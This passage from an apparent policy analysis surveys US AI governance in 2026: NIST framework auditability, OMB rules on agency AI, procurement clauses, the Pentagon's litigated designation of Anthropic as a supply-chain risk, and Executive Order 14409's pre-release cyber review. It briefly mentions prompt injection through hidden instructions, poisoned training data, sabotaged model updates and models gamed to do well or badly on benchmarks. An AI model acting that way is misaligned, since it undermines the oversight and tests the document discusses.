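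Guidance can also affect a company's liability without any of these steps. Crowell & Moring expects that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the cybersecurity profile as a benchmark for whether a company took proper care. The profile would not bind a court, and a company could argue that its own precautions were just as good, but that argument is harder to make if most of its competitors follow NIST's guidance.

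### Is the framework too general to audit?

Critics of the Risk Management Framework say that an auditor cannot test a company against it. Its first item, on understanding and documenting legal requirements, doesn't specify what evidence an auditor should collect or what result counts as a failure. One auditor might accept a two-page memo, while another might ask for a list of every AI system and the laws that apply to each.

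NIST does not define when an organisation has met an item in its AI Risk Management Framework, so people who want to audit against the framework have to write their own tests. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, used AI to draft a comparison of the framework's 72 items with a set of controls he had developed. He judged that his controls met 47 items directly and 25 only in part. Without a NIST definition, another reviewer could reasonably reach different totals.

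The problem extends beyond this framework. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, a NIST report found that AI standards often lack clear metrics. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to audit, because it sets requirements for managing AI and outside bodies can certify that a company meets them. But a company with a certified management process may still have dangerous models.

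Defenders reply that more organisations adopt guidance when it is flexible. A document with detailed pass marks could hardly suit both a hospital and a frontier AI developer, and a small company might give up on it. The best evidence comes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is similarly flexible. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 per cent of American organisations used it in 2015, a year after its release, and projected 50 per cent by 2020. Those figures don't show how thoroughly the organisations applied it. NIST also publishes examples of organisations that use its AI framework, but these don't establish how widely it is used.

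Wide adoption would not prove that the framework reduces harm, either. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025), written for NIST, outlines a way to test whether AI standards achieve their goals, which it describes as promoting innovation and competition, minimising harm and building public trust. NIST had approved an early version for public comment in November 2024. The method is a "theory of change", which sets out the steps by which a standard is supposed to produce its results so that researchers can check each one. For the AI framework, researchers would need to know whether companies that adopted it changed their testing, and whether they then had fewer or less serious incidents than similar companies that did not adopt it.

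The defenders have the better case as long as the framework is a planning tool, because a company gains something from working through the questions even if no one checks its answers. The critics' objection is much stronger once a law offers protection in return for compliance. A Texas company cannot be sure its efforts amount to substantial compliance, and the state's attorney general may struggle to show they do not. The government could catch MORSECORP's false score because SP 800-171 contains 110 requirements that an assessor can check. The AI control overlays would be similarly precise, which makes them better suited than the framework to a contract or a rule, but NIST has not yet published a full draft of the first one.

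## Rules for the AI that agencies use and buy

The government has more control over AI that it uses or buys. OMB tells agencies what precautions to take before AI influences a decision about someone's benefits or medical care, and agencies set requirements for suppliers in contracts. Neither needs a new AI statute. An agency that doesn't take the precautions is supposed to stop using the system, but it reports only to OMB. A contractor that lies about its security, however, can owe the government triple damages. In 2026 the Pentagon went further and excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

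### What OMB requires of agencies

Under Biden, OMB issued its first government-wide policy on agencies' use of AI, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024. On April 3, 2025, Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21 and released a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22. In the White House announcement (2025), federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

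M-25-21 nevertheless kept most of the Biden administration's structure. Each agency must still have a chief AI officer, list its AI uses in an inventory and take extra precautions with the riskiest uses. These precautions are mandatory, unlike NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Large agencies must also write an AI strategy, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* lists among the main duties.

These rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The consultancy ML Strategies lists decisions on civil rights, housing, credit, employment and health among those covered. The memo presumes that some uses, such as medical diagnosis, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system does not meet the definition.

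| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest uses | Two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category, high-impact |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Independent evaluation | A separate practice | A review within the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | No separate practice, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
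| People harmed by a decision | Notice, human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out of the AI | Human review and appeal |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |

Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right of appeal, because a person who loses a benefit can ask for human review of the AI's part in the decision only if they know AI was involved.

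An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would seriously impede critical operations. The agency has to tell OMB about each waiver, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. An agency must stop using any other high-impact system that does not meet the practices.

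### A Veterans Affairs system under the rules

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has declared its "Summarization of Clinical Data" use case high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A doctor who reads a summary of a long medical record may never see an allergy that the software left out. M-25-21 has seven minimum practices, and the last column gives an example of how the VA could meet each one.

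| Practice | What the agency must do | Example for clinical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the system in conditions close to real use | Clinicians compare several hundred summaries with the full records and count serious omissions |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, effects on privacy and rights, costs, an independent review and who accepts the risk | A VA employee who did not work on the project reviews it, and a named official signs |
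| Monitoring | Watch for falling performance and harm | Clinicians repeat the comparison after the supplier changes the model |
| Training | Make sure operators understand the system's limits | Doctors learn which details the software tends to miss |
| Human oversight | Keep people able to intervene, with safeguards against serious harm | A doctor checks allergies and drugs in the original record before prescribing |
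| Remedies or appeals | Give people timely human review where appropriate | A veteran refused a treatment can have another clinician read the full record |
| Feedback | Seek the views of users and the public | The VA asks doctors and veterans' groups about errors |

If the VA had tested the software but not finished its impact assessment by April 3, 2026, it would have had to switch the software off or obtain a waiver. A waiver on safety grounds might be plausible if doctors missed more without the summaries than with them, but convenience would not justify one.

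An easier way for the VA to avoid the seven practices would be to argue that the doctor's own judgement is the principal basis for treatment and that the summary only informs it. The system would then no longer be high-impact, and they wouldn't apply. The VA hasn't done this for clinical summaries, but other agencies have used the argument.

### How many high-impact uses agencies declared

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies declared 445 of them (12 per cent) high-impact, and the VA accounts for 215 of those. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to list every high-impact use individually. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to contribute, and other agencies can leave out national security uses, so the inventory omits some of the government's most dangerous applications.

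| | 2024 inventory, first release | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 1,757 | 3,611 |
| Uses in the riskiest categories | 227 | 445 |
| Extensions or waivers | 206 extensions | No total reported |
| Uses that met every practice | No total reported | No total reported |

Of the 227 riskiest uses in 2024, OMB gave extensions to 206, or 91 per cent, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, reducing newly discovered risks and impact assessments. The other 21 uses had no extension, but that doesn't show that they complied.

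Later additions to the 2024 inventory complicate comparisons. Government Executive calculates that the number of uses rose 105 per cent in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the rise at nearly 70 per cent and the earlier share of rights- or safety-impacting uses at about 16 per cent. Some of the growth also comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies that submitted uses for 2025, up from 21 in 2023.

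Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies changed their inventories, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. An agency may have had a good reason to remove a label, such as finding that the software only sorted mail. But removing a label also ends the duty to comply, and an outsider who sees only the edited entry can't tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

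FedScoop also found 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, about one for every four they declared high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory at Brookings, said many agencies justified this by saying AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she called extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision. The Biden memo also used "principal basis", but it presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI significantly influenced the outcome.

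Friedler's test is better suited to software that advises people, which is how agencies use much of their AI. But it would put more systems under the rules, and agencies already struggled to finish the paperwork for 227 systems. OMB could offset the extra work by requiring less of agencies when a system has only a small influence on a decision.

Friedler also noted that the VA had published more about its precautions in 2024 than in 2025. She accepted that the department might still be taking the same care, but said the missing detail made her much less confident. Outsiders must rely mostly on what agencies publish, because M-25-21 does not require an independent body to check an agency's claims. The inventories are fairly secure because a 2022 statute requires them, so a president cannot abolish them by replacing a memo.

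### What agencies must ask of suppliers

Several of the newest demands on AI suppliers were still some way from taking effect in December 2026.

| Instrument | Main demands on suppliers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-22 | Limits on the use of government data, protection against lock-in | In force for agencies since 2025 |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | "Unbiased" language models and documents about how they work | In force for agencies since December 2025 |
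| General Services Administration (GSA) clause 552.239-7001 | Data safeguards for language models | Proposed in March 2026 and revised in June; apparently not final |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act | Security framework for AI the Pentagon buys | Law since December 2025, but needs a Pentagon rule to bind contractors |
| Defence cybersecurity clause and certification | 110 requirements from NIST's SP 800-171 | In force, with certification phased in until 2028 |

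M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from autumn 2025 onwards. Agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. They must also make sure they can move their data and models to a competitor. Contracts for systems intended for high-impact use must give the agency what it needs to carry out the practices in M-25-21. The VA, for example, needs suppliers to tell it about model updates so that it can repeat its tests.

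The memo also changes how agencies buy AI. An agency must bring together staff from its legal, privacy, civil liberties, technology and purchasing offices before acquiring AI, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes a strong preference for American-made products. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that adding AI guidance to the ordinary purchasing rules confuses agencies and vendors, particularly about when to assess risks during a purchase.

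M-26-04 carries out Trump's July 2025 order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being factually accurate and indicating uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so a developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless users ask for them or can readily see that they are there. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

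At a minimum, a supplier has to provide an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. These requirements are easy to check, but neutrality is much harder because two testers may disagree about whether an answer on immigration is balanced, and OMB has not set a pass mark. Failing could be expensive for the supplier, because Trump's order also calls for contracts that make it pay for removing a non-compliant model.

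### The proposed GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which other agencies buy. A clause added to the Schedule could reach a large part of the federal market at once. On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed such a clause in a nine-page draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Contracting officers would have had to include the clause in every Schedule contract for AI.

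The draft was ambitious. It would have overridden a seller's own licence terms, even ones the government had accepted before, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* lists several further demands:

- suppliers would report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 72 hours;
- GSA could test their systems, including for "ideological neutrality";
- the government could use the AI for any lawful government purpose.

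Most frontier developers sell to the government, so the 72-hour rule could have used contracts to achieve some of what the Super Intelligence Force later tried to achieve with an announcement. But the rule would not have covered an incident like Anthropic's visa applications, because no computer system was breached.

GSA also tried to add the clause quickly. It sought comments on the clause as a Schedule update instead of using notice-and-comment rulemaking, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains, and planned to add it in late March or April. Industry objected. GSA postponed the clause to a later update and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

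On June 17 GSA proposed a narrower version that covers only large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also made concessions to suppliers, who could withhold trade secrets from the documents they hand over, would have limited liability for removing a model, and would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA ended a contract for cause. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), contractors that process government data with language models would still have substantial obligations. GSA does not appear to have adopted a final clause yet.

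### How a NIST document became a condition of defence work

SP 800-171, which covers sensitive but unclassified government information on a company's own computers, is the best precedent for how an AI standard might become binding on suppliers. The Pentagon added it to defence contracts in stages.

1. **June 2015:** NIST publishes SP 800-171.
2. **August 2015:** the Pentagon writes it into the standard cybersecurity clause for defence contracts. Contractors eventually get until December 31, 2017, to meet its requirements.
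3. **November 2020:** contractors must start scoring themselves against the 110 requirements and filing the result with the Pentagon. A perfect score is 110 and the lowest is minus 203, because missing an important control costs several points.
4. **December 2024:** a rule establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme takes effect. It sets up a system for checking contractors' claims.
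5. **November 10, 2025:** the Pentagon starts to put CMMC requirements into new contracts, at first mostly in the form of self-assessments.
6. **November 10, 2026:** the scheduled start of a second phase, in which many contractors need a certificate from an outside assessor to win work.
7. **November 2028:** the scheduled end of the phase-in.

CMMC has three levels. A company that holds only basic contract information checks itself against 15 requirements. A company that holds more sensitive information must meet all 110 requirements in SP 800-171. The small group of companies working on the most critical programmes must meet 24 more and pass a government assessment. Contractors must pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle the same information.

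Routine outside certification is scheduled to start more than eleven years after NIST's publication. For most of that time, the Pentagon had a binding clause but largely relied on contractors' own claims of compliance.

The main penalty for a false assurance comes from the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but the falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

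Georgia Tech's research corporation settled such a case, brought by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, for $875,000 in September 2025. The government alleged that a lab working on Pentagon cyber-defence contracts had run without antivirus software until December 2021, and that Georgia Tech had reported a campus-wide score of 98 although it had no campus-wide system to assess. The settlement was not an admission of liability, and the two whistleblowers received $201,250. As in the MORSECORP case, the government relied on a specific score that the contractor had filed.

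SP 800-171 already affects how defence contractors use AI. A contractor that pastes sensitive Pentagon information into an outside chatbot puts it on another company's cloud service, which must meet federal security standards. But these rules cover the security of the information, not the model's behaviour. A model on a fully compliant network could still give dangerous advice or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document.

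Congress addressed part of this gap in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it buys that covers threats such as poisoned training data, tampering and model theft. It has to draw on existing NIST documents and build on programmes such as CMMC, then write the framework into its purchasing regulation. It had to report its progress to Congress by June 16, 2026. The act set no deadline for contractors to comply, and it is unclear how close the Pentagon is to a rule. NIST's unfinished control overlays for AI would be a natural basis for that rule.

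### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government's harshest action against an AI supplier arose from a disagreement over contract terms, not from a breach of any of these standards. The account below relies largely on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the administration's name for it.

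US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the armed forces must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and that a company could not hold a veto over military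 operations.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the administration took four steps.

| Step | Effect | Result in court by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post of February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful; injunction against the agencies that took part |
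| Hegseth's post of February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 of title 10 | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 of title 41 | Excluded Anthropic from Pentagon purchases covered by a 2018 supply-chain law | Upheld; request for rehearing pending |

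Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a company challenges a section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to the other three steps went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who now also leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press and said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. During the case, the government moved away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and argued instead that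 the company might supply a sabotaged update.

Anthropic presented evidence, which no one rebutted, that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Its restrictions on use were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before they approve it, which would give them a chance to catch a sabotaged update. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question, and he had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

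Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under section 3252. She gave particular weight to the government's own conduct. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Federal agencies also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, its most powerful model at the time. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was trying to adopt Mythos against cyber threats while its lawyers defended the ban.

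The Pentagon had already denied Anthropic's request for reconsideration in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban a week after Lin's ruling, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

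### Why the two courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one.

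Part of the difference is in the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave these verbs their plainest meanings, so that to "manipulate" is to control skilfully and to "deny" is to decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier that openly refuses to permit certain uses can be a supply-chain risk, whatever its motives.

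The majority also deferred more to the Pentagon, holding that the department had enough evidence to conclude that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage, and that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

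The Pentagon has reason for concern, because commanders need to know in advance that a tool will work, and declining to buy Claude directly would not keep it out of systems that other contractors supply. But Lin noted that the government was free to choose a different supplier, and the Pentagon could have barred Claude from particular systems through ordinary contract terms. The majority's reading also has no obvious limit, since most commercial software comes with restrictions on its use, and a supplier that enforces them could be a security risk under the same definition. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors.

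The financial stakes are far larger than in a typical cybersecurity settlement. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures she blocked could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they came back into force. The company could not have avoided them by passing an audit or correcting a score, because the Pentagon did not accuse it of failing an audit or scoring too low.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C.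 Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News. While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from purchases that section 4713 covers, but it cannot use Hegseth's February order to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in unrelated work.

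## Voluntary agreements on pre-release access and audits

Purchasing rules affect only AI developers that sell to the government. Federal agencies rely on voluntary agreements to test new models before release and to have outsiders check how developers control them. CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, has made such agreements with five developers. Executive Order 14409 created a separate review for models with strong hacking abilities, and in September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. No federal statute requires any of this, but OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 suggests that companies may find government requests hard to refuse.

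### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Early access can reveal a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. Access after release lets the government examine the version that people use, which may have different safeguards from the one it saw earlier. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing in May 2026.

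The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so someone who uses a new model has no sure way to learn whether CAISI tested it, what the testers found or whether the developer changed anything as a result. CAISI also cannot block a release. If its staff discovered a week before launch that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could warn the developer and other agencies but could not postpone the launch.

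Some opponents of AI regulation think these agreements are enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, endorsed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law. Developers would share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models had materially new capabilities, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response. The institute warned that any regulatory "choke point" would eventually become a tool of political power.

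In June, Trump instead set up a second review with the NSA in the lead. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult.

### Order 14409 step by step

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to build a classified test and a voluntary framework around it. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process, which measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
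2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the designation.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's intellectual property and keep its information confidential.
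5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.
6. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses. The order sets no waiting period for this step and requires no approval.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on March 31, the government could have it from March 1. The public would get it only after the partners had used it for a while, and the order doesn't limit how long that can last. A developer that participated fully could therefore hold back a finished model from the public for well over a month.

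Trusted partners get access first because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A bank with early access can find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. A separate provision of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the order does not define a trusted partner or set out how a hospital might become one.

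Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that receives a model early may therefore be a potential user as well as a tester.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be a covered frontier model, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine it. The Congressional Research Service adds that coverage could be incomplete if major developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find every risk. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

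Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because it cites no statute that would authorize one. The disclaimer limits only how officials may read section 3. It doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic ten days later with export controls.

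### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

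The next day representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, met the Office of the National Cyber Director to review it. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the text may not have been final. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together for the White House, with no single official in charge.

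The clearest detail reported about the framework is that it would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Two people at the meeting told reporters that the government would not put such models through voluntary testing for now, according to 高. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open models, saying these models increase competition and help defenders.

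The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone. If a developer discovers a problem after release, it can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but it cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. If an open model passed the NSA's threshold, the weeks before its release would be the government's only chance to act. The exemption makes sense only while open models stay well below that threshold, and outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is secret.

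Officials disclosed the framework's details only to those at the meeting. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely excluded developers of open-source models, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what criteria the government used to assess models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) pressed the administration on the framework, which she called secretive.

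As of September 10, the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) found that it was still unreleased on October 13 and listed things the public did not know in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose own institute tests frontier models. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

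There are good reasons to classify the benchmark's test questions, and perhaps its threshold. Published tests could show attackers which techniques work, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But these reasons don't explain why the government must also hide the procedure, such as how a developer applies, who decides and what happens if it and the government disagree.

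### Voluntary in law, licensing in practice?

OpenAI first dealt with the new arrangements before the framework existed, when it launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 only as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The company said that it had limited the launch at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

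Adam Conner, who also wrote the October analysis of the framework, uses these events as his main evidence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they give the president control over which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. He thinks OpenAI agreed to the June request because the government had just forced two Anthropic models off the market.

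The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested on June 16 that the action against Anthropic might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the government as vetting who could use GPT-5.6, and raised the concern that such limits would slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security, according to 高.

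The administration, by contrast, calls the framework voluntary in its order, says it does not create a licensing requirement, and promises not to burden the industry with regulation. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch and may have had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model. Conner infers OpenAI's motive from the timing. The table compares the two accounts with an ordinary licensing system.

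| | Typical licensing system | Order 14409 as written | GPT-5.6 in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without approval | Illegal | Legal | Legal, but OpenAI waited |
| Criteria | Published | Classified threshold | None published |
| Time limit | Set by law or rule | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None announced; it took 12 days |
| Challenge in court | Possible after a refusal | No formal decision to challenge | No formal decision to challenge |

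"Licensing" overstates the government's legal power, because OpenAI could have gone ahead with an open launch without breaking any licensing law. But the term is a fair description of the pressure on developers. The government can impose export controls on a model or stop buying from its developer, so a refusal could hurt a company far more than a few weeks' delay would.

Because the arrangement is informal, developers also lack protections that a licensing system would give them. A company that is refused a licence can usually ask for reasons and challenge the refusal in court, but a company that is asked to wait has no decision to appeal and no date by which the government must decide.

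Secret criteria make favouritism hard to detect or disprove. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Nothing links the gift to the approval of GPT-5.6. But without published criteria, the administration cannot show that it would have treated a company with no such ties the same way.

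Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a power to restrict dangerous models temporarily. He wants Congress to define that power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

### NSA as author and judge of the standard

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu accepts the order's goals but objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides whether a model meets it. Liu argues that no outside expert would be able to catch a mistake in either.

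The order's wording is less clear than this suggests. The statement that the director makes "such a determination" directly follows a clause about setting the threshold, while the part about individual models refers only to "the Federal Government". Liu's reading is still the natural one, since no other official is an obvious choice for the role concerning individual models.

The same people would design the benchmark and review its results, so errors could go unnoticed. If the benchmark were too easy to pass, the NSA would designate harmless models and delay their release to partners. If it missed a new kind of attack, a dangerous model would escape review.

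Liu proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are research organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.
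- NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs.

Liu acknowledges that the first change would take time and money. She considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But if an assessor needed ten of the 30 days, the NSA would have only 20 to check the work and reach a decision. A longer window would give the NSA more time, but banks and utilities would have to wait longer to start using the model to find their own weaknesses.

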